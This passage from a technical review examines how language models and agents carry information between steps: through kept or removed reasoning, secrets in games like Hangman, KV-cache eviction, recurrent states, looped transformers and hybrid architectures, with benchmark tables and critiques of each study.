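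MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, used its model M2 to compare both versions. The table gives M2's scores on five benchmarks. In Tau², the agent serves simulated customers. In BrowseComp, it searches the web for facts that are hard to find, and in SWE-bench Verified, it fixes bugs from real software projects. GAIA and xBench contain mixed tasks for assistants.

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning removed | Difference |
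|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The company's technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes the same kind of test but gives no scores. It lists software engineering among the tasks with particularly large gains, although SWE-bench Verified shows the smallest gain in the earlier figures. MiniMax may have used other software tests or a later model for the report, but this can't be checked without the scores. A small gain on SWE-bench Verified would make sense, because a programming agent records many of its conclusions in the files it edits and can read them there.

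These results don't show whether the agent used the words or the vectors stored with them. When the software removes reasoning from the history, the model processes only the shortened text, so it has neither the removed words nor their vectors.

MiniMax fine-tuned M2 on histories in which reasoning alternates with actions and results. Deleting the reasoning makes the history unfamiliar, so the model may do worse even if the actions and results contain everything it needs. Resetting a recurrent state in the middle of an episode causes the same problem.

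To separate the two effects, researchers could train one version of the model with earlier reasoning in its histories and another without, then test each in the format it was trained on. If the first version still did better, the text must contribute something that the second couldn't recover from the actions and results. Without such a comparison, the 23-point drop on Tau² shows the effect of removing the reasoning from this model, and may overstate how much information the text carries.

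Agents can sometimes cope with losing even more of their history. In its later BrowseComp tests, MiniMax deleted all of the agent's replies and tool results whenever the history filled more than 30 per cent of the context. M2.7, a newer version of the model, scored 77.8 under this rule, so an agent that can search again evidently doesn't need an unbroken record of its earlier steps. The models and set-ups differ too much to compare this score with the 44.0 in the table.

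### A secret that stays out of the conversation

When software removes an agent's written reasoning, the agent can often work out the same conclusions again from the remaining text. It can't recover a free choice this way, such as the secret word in a game of Hangman, where the host shows where each guessed letter occurs without revealing the word. If a model hosting the game picks the word in its private reasoning and the software then discards that reasoning, nothing in the conversation records the choice.

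Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their agent sees only the public conversation. If H is the conversation so far and x is the player's new message, the agent draws its reply y from a probability distribution π that depends on nothing else:

y ~ π(· | H, x)

The argument has three premises.

1. At some point in the game, the public conversation fits at least two secrets. If the host has revealed only that the word has three letters with an "a" in the middle, it could be "cat" or "car".
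2. Some message requires different replies for the two secrets. If the player guesses "t", the host must accept it for "cat" and reject it for "car".
3. The agent's probabilities are the same in both cases, because the conversation and the message are the same.

The same probabilities cannot guarantee acceptance in one case and rejection in the other, so the agent must fail for at least one of the two secrets. It could avoid this by giving up secrecy.

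The theorem applies only when the secret varies independently of the conversation, which is its third premise. An agent that always chooses "jazz" can answer every guess correctly without recording its choice, because its weights determine the word. An agent could also use a fixed rule to derive a word from the player's opening message, then derive it again at each turn. Both agents would meet the researchers' definition of consistency, which requires only that all replies fit some fixed secret. The theorem therefore rules out remembering a choice that could have been different, but not recomputing the same choice. A language model might do the latter in principle, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

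### Splitting the conversation to test for a secret

A single conversation is a poor test, because a model without a secret can invent one when asked and then stick to it. Baldelli and colleagues therefore let the game run for four turns and then continued it in separate branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular one of five candidates, all of which fit the conversation so far and one of which was the secret the model had revealed. To pass, the model had to answer "yes" to that candidate and "no" to the other four. A model that answered each question by flipping a coin would pass 3 per cent of the time.

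They also used a second game, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a simulated medical student asks about symptoms. They ran every combination of model, game and method 50 times. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed with no private text, with all earlier reasoning kept, and with short private notes that the model had to rewrite at every turn.

| Game and model | No private text | All reasoning kept | Short notes |
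|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 82 | 56 |

Without private text, the models rarely behaved as if they had a fixed secret, so they were not reliably recomputing the same one. The objection about unfamiliar histories is weaker here than for M2, because chat software commonly drops earlier reasoning. A freely chosen word is also missing once the reasoning is removed.

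A model could score low without losing its secret. The researchers also counted a run as a failure if the model revealed the secret before the final questions. Qwen3 32B often did this in the diagnosis game when it had no private text. Other runs failed because a model rejected every candidate, including its own, or confirmed several.

GPT-OSS 120B did much better in the diagnosis game with notes than with its full reasoning, even though the notes were usually under 100 tokens and the full reasoning was about ten times as long. The full reasoning may well have contained the illness, but mixed in with much other text, whereas the notes listed the important facts in one place. If so, the model had the information in both conditions but used it more reliably when it was easy to find.

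A notebook helps only if the model writes in it. When Qwen3 32B could decide when to update its notes, it passed only 12 per cent of Hangman runs, compared with 92 per cent when the software made it update them every turn. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve facts from the conversation, scored between 0 and 14 per cent in Hangman. They couldn't retrieve the secret word because the model had never stated it in the conversation.

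These comparisons show that private text helps, but editing the text would test more directly whether the model uses it. Researchers could change the word in the notes from "cat" to "car" after a few turns, while both words still fit the conversation. A model that relies on its notes should then confirm "car" and reject "cat".

### Which products keep the reasoning

Whether a model can see its earlier reasoning often depends on the software around it. Baldelli and colleagues, citing documentation from 2025, say that standard chat interfaces discard reasoning between turns. They also recorded ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3 and Claude with Sonnet 4.5 failing at Hangman.

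In November 2025, MiniMax reported that OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions programming interface had no way to send reasoning back to the model, while Anthropic's interface did. Many applications built on Anthropic's interface still left the reasoning out. MiniMax added a separate field for reasoning to its own version of the OpenAI interface.

These descriptions are about a year old, and companies can change such settings without changing the model. Researchers therefore can't conclude much about a model from its failure at Hangman in a current product until they know what text the model received. They can't rely on the display for this, because the reasoning an application shows the user may differ from the reasoning it sends back to the model.

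### Keeping the text but dropping its cache entries

Software can also prevent a model from reading parts of its written reasoning while leaving the full text in the transcript. Long reasoning fills the KV cache, so some systems save memory by discarding entries while the model is still writing. The model can then no longer look up the parts of the text whose entries were discarded.

*Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) compares several rules for choosing which cache entries to keep. The rules were tested on eight sets of reasoning questions, allowing up to 2,048 generated tokens per answer and between 128 and 512 cache entries. The table shows the percentage accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on school mathematics problems.

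| Entries kept | 128 entries | 512 entries |
|---|---|---|
| All (no limit) | 70 | 70 |
| Those that recent tokens attended to most (SnapKV-D) | 72 | 72 |
| The newest, and those with the most attention overall (H2O) | 37 | 61 |
| The first few and the newest (StreamingLLM) | 6 | 56 |
| Those with the shortest key vectors (KNorm) | 0 | 28 |

With the best rule, a very small cache worked almost as well as the full one. On harder problems from mathematics competitions, the same model scored 42 per cent with 128 entries and 46 per cent with the full cache, although its answers averaged about 1,700 tokens. But the limit applies to each attention head separately, so a token dropped by one head may be kept by another. SnapKV-D also discards entries only once every 128 tokens, so the cache can presumably grow well beyond 128 entries between discards.

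The poor results for StreamingLLM show that the newest text isn't enough, but they don't show that the model needed its older reasoning, because StreamingLLM also drops most of the question. The researchers found that the two most successful rules kept more of the important words from the question. Keeping the whole question and discarding only entries from the reasoning would separate the effect of losing reasoning from the effect of losing the question.

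Some rules also made the models write more. With KNorm, this model's answers to the competition problems averaged about 2,000 tokens, close to the limit, compared with about 1,700 for the full cache. In one example, it kept restating the same exchange rates between stickers and buttons and never reached an answer. Accuracy may therefore have fallen partly because the models ran out of tokens while trying to recover lost information.

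The cache entries that SnapKV-D keeps, like the notes that models store at prefill, may contain results from text that the model can no longer read. SnapKV-D's success therefore doesn't show that the model could have done without that text. Researchers could test whether the kept entries contain such results by deleting the tokens whose entries were discarded and running prefill on the remaining text. If accuracy then fell, the kept entries must have held information that the remaining text lacks.

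## What each mechanism can hold and compute on the same tasks

Most of the experiments so far examined one mechanism at a time. Giving different networks the same task shows more directly what each mechanism can hold. The simplest such task is copying, in which a model reads a string and then writes it out.

### Copying a string

Suppose the string has L symbols, drawn at random from an alphabet of D symbols, so there are Dᴸ possible strings. A recurrent network reads the whole string before it starts to write. If it always writes the most probable symbol, its state at that moment determines everything it writes afterwards, because its only new inputs are its own outputs. A network whose state can take S different values can therefore write at most S different strings, and its error rate is at least

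1 − S / Dᴸ

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) conclude that a network fails to copy more than half of all strings if its state has fewer than L · log₂ D − 1 bits, where L is the string's length and D is the number of possible symbols. For 300 random letters, that is about 1,409 bits. A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each has 32,000 bits, so at this length the bound rules out very few networks.

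They also prove that a transformer with two layers can copy very long strings. It takes the last n symbols it has written, finds where they occur in the original and writes the symbol that follows them there. This can fail only if the same n symbols occur twice. In a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of D, the probability of that is below L²/Dⁿ, which is less than 0.8 per cent for 300 letters and n = 5. This result is consistent with the counting argument because the transformer's cache grows with the string.

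In the experiments, the transformers and Mamba models had about 160 million parameters. The LSTM had 40 million because the researchers couldn't train a larger one. On strings of up to 300 letters, the best recurrent model needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers, and the LSTM didn't learn the task. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length. The best transformer was still almost perfect at 1,000 letters, but it used a position encoding the researchers designed for this kind of lookup. A transformer with the common rotary encoding did much worse on long strings.

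Fifty letters contain only 235 bits, so the recurrent networks failed long before reaching the limit of their memory. Training had not taught them a copying method that worked on strings longer than those in the training data.

Jelassi and colleagues tested whether the transformer copied by lookup. They placed the same run of letters twice in each string, usually with a different letter after it each time. Runs of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy fell with runs of five or more, as one would expect if the model searches for about the last five letters.

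Another experiment confirmed that recurrent networks retrieve information much better if the question comes first. Each model had to find a short sequence in a longer string and write what followed it. When the short sequence was given after the string, the recurrent networks did badly on strings longer than those in training. When it was given before the string, they were perfect at every length tested and beat two of the transformers.

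The researchers also compared two families of language models pretrained on the same text, Pythia (a transformer) and Mamba. Mamba was slightly better at predicting text, but the smallest Pythia, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion, at looking up a number in a phone book with at least 70 entries. These early Mamba models lack the delta rule and attention layers, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current designs.

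### Recall with larger and smaller states

*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) varied the size of the state directly. The networks used gated linear attention, whose state size is proportional to a dimension m. They read a list of key-value pairs and had to return the values for given keys. The table shows average accuracy over five training runs.

| Pairs | m = 4 | m = 16 | m = 64 | m = 128 | Smallest m that reached 90%: median (range) |
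|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 8 (4 to 16) |
| 16 | 23% | 67% | 98% | 99% | 32 (16 to 64) |
| 24 | 10% | 38% | 91% | 96% | 64 (32 to 128) |

A model with ordinary attention got at least 99.9 per cent right on average for every list length. The recurrent networks needed a larger state for longer lists, as expected from the counting argument, but the state had to be far larger than the theoretical minimum. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, 24 pairs contain at most 288 bits, while a state with m = 64 has roughly 8,000 numbers in each layer. How a network updates its state also made a large difference. Plain linear attention got at most 9 per cent right with 24 pairs, even at m = 128, where the gated version got 96 per cent.

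According to Zhang, *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) shows that how well recurrent models recall depends strongly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Some of the reported gap therefore comes from poorly chosen settings. Zhang used a single learning rate throughout, so better-tuned networks might have managed with smaller states. Tuning cannot get a network past the counting bound, but nearly all the failures described here happened well within it.

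### Following a program

Copying and recall require a model to keep many separate items, whereas two tests by Keiblinger require it to track one small piece of information that keeps changing. The first test uses short programs made of labelled blocks. Each block does some arithmetic, and the result determines which later block the program jumps to. The model predicts which of two places the program will stop in, so guessing is right about half the time. The table gives the best accuracy on new programs, with the number of layers in brackets.

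| Maximum number of blocks | Transformer | Mamba | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% (6) | 98% (8) | 96% (1) |
| 8 | 68% (6) | 95% (14) | 97% (1) |
| 16 | not tested | 88% (16) | 95% (1) |
| 32 | not tested | not tested | 86% (1) |

Keiblinger attributes these results to the limited number of sequential operations that a transformer or Mamba can perform. That fits Mamba's need for more layers on longer programs, but it doesn't fully explain the transformers' scores. Transformers with two to five layers learned the training programs of up to four blocks almost perfectly, yet got only 74 to 79 per cent of new ones right. They seem to have memorised the examples instead of learning how to follow a program, and more training data might have helped.

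In the other test, which makes a cleaner comparison, a model receives a sequence of moves through a fixed maze and has to report the current position after each one. If the input includes whether each move succeeded or hit a wall, the model only has to count the successful moves in each direction, and both an LSTM and a transformer got everything right. Keiblinger then hid the outcome of 20 per cent of the moves. To work out whether a hidden move succeeded, the model must have tracked its position up to that point. With 64 hidden outcomes, a one-layer LSTM was right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a one-layer transformer and 83 per cent for a four-layer one. The LSTM did better only when each update depended on the result of the previous one.

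### Counting what persists between steps

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers many times before it answers. Zhang compares two kinds of loop with written reasoning by counting how many bits each can change and carry from one step to the next.

| Design | What it carries | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed loop | s vectors, called slots | s · d · p |
| Full-sequence loop | one vector for each of the n input positions | n · d · p |
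| Written reasoning | ℓ tokens from a vocabulary of V | ℓ · log₂ V |

Here d is the number of entries in a vector and p is the number of bits per entry. The input doesn't count as stored information, because all three designs can reread it at every step. A compressed loop therefore has to store only its intermediate results, unlike a recurrent agent, which sees each observation once.

A loop can carry more information than written reasoning. With eight slots, each holding a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers, it carries 524,288 bits, and a model would have to write about 31,000 tokens to match that. But the loop's capacity is fixed, so written reasoning can carry more if it grows long enough.

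Zhang's theorem is about this difference in growth. An ordinary computer can simulate a compressed loop by storing its slots and reading through the input one token at a time whenever the loop uses attention. It can reuse the same working memory on every pass, so running the loop for T passes adds only a counter. The total memory it needs is proportional to at most

s · d · p + log n + log T

If the slots grow no faster than a fixed power of log n and the number of passes is polynomial in n, the memory needed for the whole simulation also grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. This growth is very slow, since (log₂ n)² is only about 400 for an input of a million tokens.

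Computing the output of a given Boolean circuit probably takes more memory than such a loop has. This problem is P-complete, so a computer that could solve it in so little memory could do the same for every problem solvable in polynomial time. Complexity theorists generally assume that this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such loop can solve the circuit problem for inputs of every length, although a transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can.

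The theorem doesn't apply to full-sequence loops, whose memory grows with the input. It also doesn't give the input length at which a particular compressed loop would fail.

Zhang also trained loops on a task called pointer chasing. The input is 16 cells, each pointing to a cell. The model is given k starting cells and has to follow the pointers from each for four steps. An answer counts only if all k end points are correct. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over ten training runs.

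| Starting cells | 1 slot | 2 slots | 4 slots | 8 slots | 16 slots | Full-sequence loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 93 | 94 | 88 | 84 | 94 |
| 2 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 54 | 100 |

Loops with fewer slots than starting cells always did badly, even when they ran the same block 16 times. They had enough bits, since naming one of 16 cells takes four bits, eight current positions need 32, and a single slot has 64 numbers. Zhang therefore treats the slots as separate registers and doesn't claim that the experiment tests the theorem. The results suggest that training didn't find a way to keep several positions in one slot.

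Having enough slots didn't guarantee success either. Zhang attributes the mixed results with larger numbers of slots to luck in individual training runs, and with 16 slots and eight starting cells the runs did range from 11 to 99 per cent. But with eight slots and eight starting cells, all ten runs scored 4 or 5 per cent, which doesn't look like luck. These scores may exaggerate the failure, because an answer counts as correct only if all eight chains are right. If errors on different chains were independent, a model that followed each chain correctly two-thirds of the time would get all eight right only 4 per cent of the time.

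### Should the cache count as memory?

Zhang counts the written tokens but leaves out the KV cache. This is justified for measuring what information persists, because the model can rebuild the cache from the text in a single pass. A loop's state can also be rebuilt from the input, but rebuilding the state after 100 passes takes 100 passes, so it makes sense to count that state.

In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the cache takes up about 62,000 times as many bits as the tokens themselves, so written reasoning is not a compact memory in practice. Zhang's accounting fails when the cache no longer matches the text, for example when software has deleted a passage but kept the cache entries for the text after it. It also can't explain why filler tokens help, because it leaves out temporary workspace, such as the positions that a row of dots provides.

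### Recurrent networks that write

A recurrent network can also write out its reasoning, which may help compensate for its fixed-size state. In *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025) prove that, under a widely believed assumption about computational complexity, small recurrent networks can solve some problems with written steps that they cannot solve without them.

But writing doesn't help a recurrent network retrieve something it has already lost. Suppose the network reads a phone book and only then receives a name to look up. Everything it writes from that point depends only on the name and its state after reading the phone book. For the network to answer correctly for every name, that state must contain the whole phone book, so it has to grow in proportion to the phone book, however long the reasoning is. A transformer avoids this problem because it can still attend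 to the phone book while it reasons.

Some tasks require retrieval even though they don't look like retrieval tasks. Wen and colleagues use the example of deciding whether a network of points and lines is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two points. Suppose each of many points has a line to one of two hubs, and the last line in the input joins two of these points. The result is a tree only if those two points belong to different hubs. Because the last line determines which two points matter, the model must retain the hub of every point until then.

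Wen and colleagues prove that either of two additions closes the gap. In the first, the network writes a search pattern, and software searches the entire context, including the network's own notes, and appends the match. The second is a single transformer layer at the end of the network. With either addition and enough written steps, a recurrent network of fixed size can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Looking up only the token that follows a given token is not enough. These proofs show what a network could do with suitable weights, and the researchers note that no training data yet exist for the search method.

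Experiments with small models fit the theory. Neither Mamba nor a transformer could learn to solve the tree problem without written steps. With written steps, Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 points, but adding search brought every model close to perfect accuracy. A Mamba model with one transformer layer did about as well as a transformer.

They also tested three language models with about 1.3 billion parameters on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. All three could answer the questions when given only those two paragraphs. As the researchers mixed in up to six irrelevant paragraphs, the recurrent model got worse fastest, and a hybrid with four attention layers did much better. When the two relevant paragraphs always came last, all three models' performance stayed stable, so the length of the text didn't cause the decline. The recurrent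 model's state could probably hold all eight paragraphs, so it again seems to have failed to keep the right facts rather than run out of room.

The theoretical gap is one-way, since Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer with written reasoning can imitate any recurrent network of the kind they study. The transformer may need to write many tokens to do so. In their construction, it writes C + 1 tokens for each recurrent update that takes C elementary operations.

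### Remembering a sign and learning to look at it

In reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn from rewards alone what is worth remembering. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates this into two problems, remembering an early observation and working out that an early action led to a much later reward (credit assignment).

The T-maze has two versions. In the passive version, the agent sees the correct direction at the start, as in the plain corridor. In the active version, it starts one cell to the right of the sign and has to step left to read it, which benefits the agent only at the end. In both, the agent loses a little reward whenever it falls behind on its way down the corridor, so it gets immediate feedback on how to walk.

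In the passive maze, transformer agents solved every length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, transformers had an advantage over LSTMs at around 100 steps, but both did badly at 250. Since the transformer could remember a sign for 1,500 steps, it probably did badly in the active maze because it had not learned to go and read the sign.

The LSTM's results in the passive maze also reflect more than forgetting. An agent that walks straight to the junction and guesses earns 0.5 on average, but the LSTM agents earned less than that in long mazes. They must have lost reward along the way too, so their training had failed in more than one way.

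The figure of 1,500 steps also depends on the task. Transformers did only slightly better than LSTMs on long episodes of a similar task with images, where the agent had to remember a colour while it collected apples. The transformers' success rate was close to the one-third expected from guessing. Shchendrigin and colleagues' transformer agent, GTrXL, failed even in a corridor of five cells. Ni and colleagues found that LSTM agents usually needed less experience than transformers to learn robot-control tasks that require only a short memory.

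In more recent benchmarks, no architecture is clearly the best. *RLBenchNet* (2025) compares LSTM, transformer and Mamba agents trained with the same algorithm. According to its review of earlier benchmarks, transformers do well when a task needs a long but limited context, while recurrent networks often do better when the situation keeps changing or training data are scarce. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) tests memory in simulated robot tasks, many of which remain difficult for LSTM agents. When agents learned from recorded examples instead of their own attempts, GTrXL and a Mamba agent both did worse than RATE, a transformer with an added recurrent memory, especially when they had to remember one of five or nine colours.

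### The same belief state in different networks

These comparisons measure behaviour. Researchers have also looked inside networks trained on the same task and found that the mechanisms can be hard to tell apart.

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict symbols from a process with hidden states. With three hidden states, every possible belief state is a point in a triangle, and the ones that occur can form an intricate pattern. A linear map from the transformer's activations reproduced this pattern. Training need not have produced such a linear representation, since a transformer with hand-set weights can solve one of the tasks perfectly without it.

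*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) extends the comparison to recurrent networks. A transformer, an LSTM, a simpler gated network called a GRU and a plain recurrent network all developed the expected pattern when trained on the same four hidden processes. They must have produced it differently, because a recurrent network can update its previous belief with each new symbol, while a transformer has to gather the evidence through attention. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the pattern as independent of the architecture and explains how attention can build it up. A probe that finds the belief state therefore can't show whether the network carried it forward or recomputed it.

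A successful probe may not even show that the network learned anything. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on a process with four hidden states and six visible symbols, in three versions where the symbols revealed the hidden state easily, moderately well or hardly at all. The models predicted almost as well as an ideal observer, and linear probes recovered the belief state well. But the probes did about equally well on untrained transformers, and probes given only the last four symbols did as well or better.

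X therefore also changed the activations. One test replaced the activation at a single position with one from another sequence and measured how much the prediction changed. The score is the effect of donors from a different hidden state, as estimated from the activations, minus the effect of donors from the same state. It was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the moderate one and 0.002 in the hard one. Another test inserted the average activation for a chosen state. In the easy and moderate versions, this moved the prediction towards what that state would produce, while the average for a wrong state didn't. In the hard version, both averages had almost the same effect.

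Unlike the probes alone, these tests show that the prediction depends on information related to the hidden state, at least when the symbols reveal that state reasonably well. They don't isolate the belief itself, because an activation from another sequence also carries information about the symbols the model had just read. They also provide little evidence about memory, because the activations that X replaced appear to come from the last layer. That layer's output isn't available to later positions, so the change could affect only the prediction at that position.

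## Models that combine the mechanisms, and how to tell which one carries the information

A hybrid model has both recurrent and attention layers. Information it reads early on can reach a later step through the recurrent state, the KV cache, or both, and also through notes if the model writes them. The fact that the model remembers something is therefore not enough to show which route carried it.

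### Three recurrent layers for each attention layer

Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from 2026, has 32 layers. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24 of them are Gated DeltaNet layers, which update a fixed-size matrix with a version of the delta rule, and the other 8 are ordinary attention layers.

The main purpose of this layout is to save memory and computation. Only the 8 attention layers add keys and values as the text grows, so the cache grows a quarter as fast as it would with attention in all 32 layers. Suppose each attention layer stores as much per token as one in Llama 3 8B. At 131,072 tokens, 32 such layers would need 17 gigabytes and 8 would need 4.3 gigabytes. If each of the 24 recurrent layers had 32 matrices of 128 × 128 numbers, they would add about 25 megabytes in total, regardless of text length. These figures are rough estimates from layer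 counts, not measurements of Qwen3.5-4B.

Other hybrids combine recurrence and attention differently. Nemotron-H-4B has 24 recurrent layers and 4 attention layers, while Falcon-H1 runs both mechanisms in parallel in every layer. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Nemotron-3-Ultra among the recent open models that combine the two.

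The two stores can affect each other, because all layers read from and add to the same residual stream. A recurrent layer can bring forward a fact that the attention layer above it includes in a key or value. Attention can also look up a fact that a recurrent layer above it writes into its state.

### Hybrids without their attention

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention heads from three hybrids to test whether the recurrent layers can replace attention. Two were versions of RecurrentGemma, which has one attention layer for every two recurrent ones and limits attention to the last 2,048 tokens. The third was Jamba-Mini-1.6, in which one layer in eight uses attention, with no such limit.

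The researchers used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one sentence planted in a long, irrelevant text. The sentence recommended eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park, and the surrounding text came from essays. Each model received 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens, with the sentence placed at one of ten depths in each.

When Michalak and Abreu set the output of every attention head to zero, all three models scored 0 per cent, even when given the text and question twice, which can help purely recurrent models. But Jamba's retrieval stayed nearly perfect with only the five most sharply focused of the 32 heads in each layer, or about 15 per cent. The exact threshold is uncertain, since another passage in the paper describes Jamba's accuracy as declining below 27 heads and dropping sharply at six. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) supports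 the general point that a few heads are enough. It converted transformers into hybrids that kept only 2 per cent of their attention heads, chosen for their role in retrieval, and matched methods that keep 25 to 50 per cent.

In most of their tests, Michalak and Abreu removed the heads only while the model generated its answer, so the model had read the prompt normally and its recurrent state was intact. Either the state didn't contain the planted sentence, or the rest of the network couldn't use it without attention. Zeroing the heads also gives every later layer an unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the damage. The smaller RecurrentGemma was also a poor baseline, because it scored only 50.3 per cent unmodified, but 85.7 per cent when the researchers restricted its attention during generation to the planted sentence.

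The same models give some reason to doubt that attention only retrieves planted facts. Without attention, Jamba lost around 42 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but only about 7 on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks. Michalak and Abreu take this to mean that harder questions also require retrieval. That may be right, but it uses "retrieval" in a much broader sense than finding a planted fact in an essay.

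### What the recurrent state contributes

A needle test checks whether a model can repeat a fact from its context, so it can't detect information that shapes an answer without appearing in it. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested for both kinds of information in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They let Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, discarded either the recurrent state or the KV cache, and then asked a question.

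With only the cache, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their normal accuracy at recalling a value from a small dictionary or an item from a list, but with only the recurrent state they recalled nothing. When the context contained an instruction to answer in a particular language, the recurrent state alone preserved 70 to 80 per cent of the models' normal success at following it, and the cache alone preserved about 1 per cent. With only the cache, a model told to answer only in French could name French as the requested language, but it still replied to "Hello, how are you?" in English.

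Discarding the cache or the recurrent state puts the model in a condition it never encountered in training, so Afendulev and colleagues also paired the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language requested by the second. Both the cache and the state came from normal runs, so damage from discarding one of them can't explain this result.

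Ordinary questions fall between these extremes. Lee and colleagues split each input into a context and a question, and let only one mechanism carry information from the context to the question. Across six question-answering datasets, Qwen3.5-4B was right 30.2 per cent of the time with both mechanisms, 20.2 per cent with attention alone and 5.1 per cent with the recurrent state alone. Attention alone preserved 63 per cent of the model's accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the context, but only 46 per cent when it didn't.

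In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as naming a country's capital. They added this average, called a function vector, to the head's output on a prompt with no examples. If the model did better, the head's output must have contained something about the task. In two hybrids with fewer than 2 billion parameters, nearly all of the improvement came from attention heads.

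Function vectors mattered less in tasks that required understanding a passage, such as judging its sentiment, and adding vectors from recurrent heads made the hybrids worse at these tasks. Because the method acts only at the last token, it can show which layers deliver information to the answer, but another layer may have carried the information to that token.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) told models that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asked where the ball is. In four hybrids, recurrent layers passed the name "Alice", which the question doesn't mention, to an attention layer that used it to look up "garden".

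In some hybrids, the few recurrent layers after the last attention layer also contributed to retrieval. Kale and colleagues replaced the states of these layers with states from a story in which Alice is in the kitchen. The odds of "kitchen" against "garden" were 2.7 times as high in Nemotron-H as with states from a story in which she is in the garden, and three other hybrids showed smaller increases. Three more hybrids showed no such effect. Even in Nemotron-H, the change never made "kitchen" the top prediction when the rest of the model ran normally.

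So Michalak and Abreu's result largely holds for exact lookup, including in hybrids whose recurrent layers use the delta rule. Recurrent layers can sometimes look up facts too, however. For other uses of earlier text, such as following an instruction about language, the recurrent state can matter far more than the cache.

### How training divides the work

The division of work between layers may depend on which layers learn a skill first. Training changes weights in response to the model's remaining errors, so once one layer can supply the right answer, little error remains for the others to learn from. Shen and colleagues call this competing learning.

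One study trained small hybrids, with two attention layers and two Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) layers, to repeat five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. It measured a layer's contribution by replacing the layer's output at the last position with its output from a sequence containing a different digit. The more this reduced the model's preference for the right digit, the more the layer had contributed.

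In these models, the recurrent KDA layers came to do most of the retrieval. When the researchers froze the KDA weights partway through training, the attention layers' contribution rose at once, and the training signal reaching them grew to about ten times its usual strength. If the freeze began before about step 125, the attention layers still contributed more than the KDA layers after the KDA weights could change again, but if it began later, the KDA layers came to contribute more again. Attention also did better when more of the training examples had long gaps.

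These models had only 3.6 million parameters, and five digits fit easily into a recurrent state, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that large hybrids retrieve through attention. Both results can hold if model size and training data, as well as the kinds of layer, affect which layers carry the information, but no experiment here tests that directly.

Shen and colleagues also pretrained hybrids of up to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, freezing the recurrent layers during an initial stage. Scores on recall tasks improved at all six model sizes, rising from 36.5 to 38.1 per cent in the largest. In a model with 510 million parameters, three attention heads became critical for long-range retrieval, compared with one under normal training. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports a related effect in models that combine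 full attention with attention to a window of recent tokens. Larger windows substantially delayed the training of retrieval heads in the full-attention layers.

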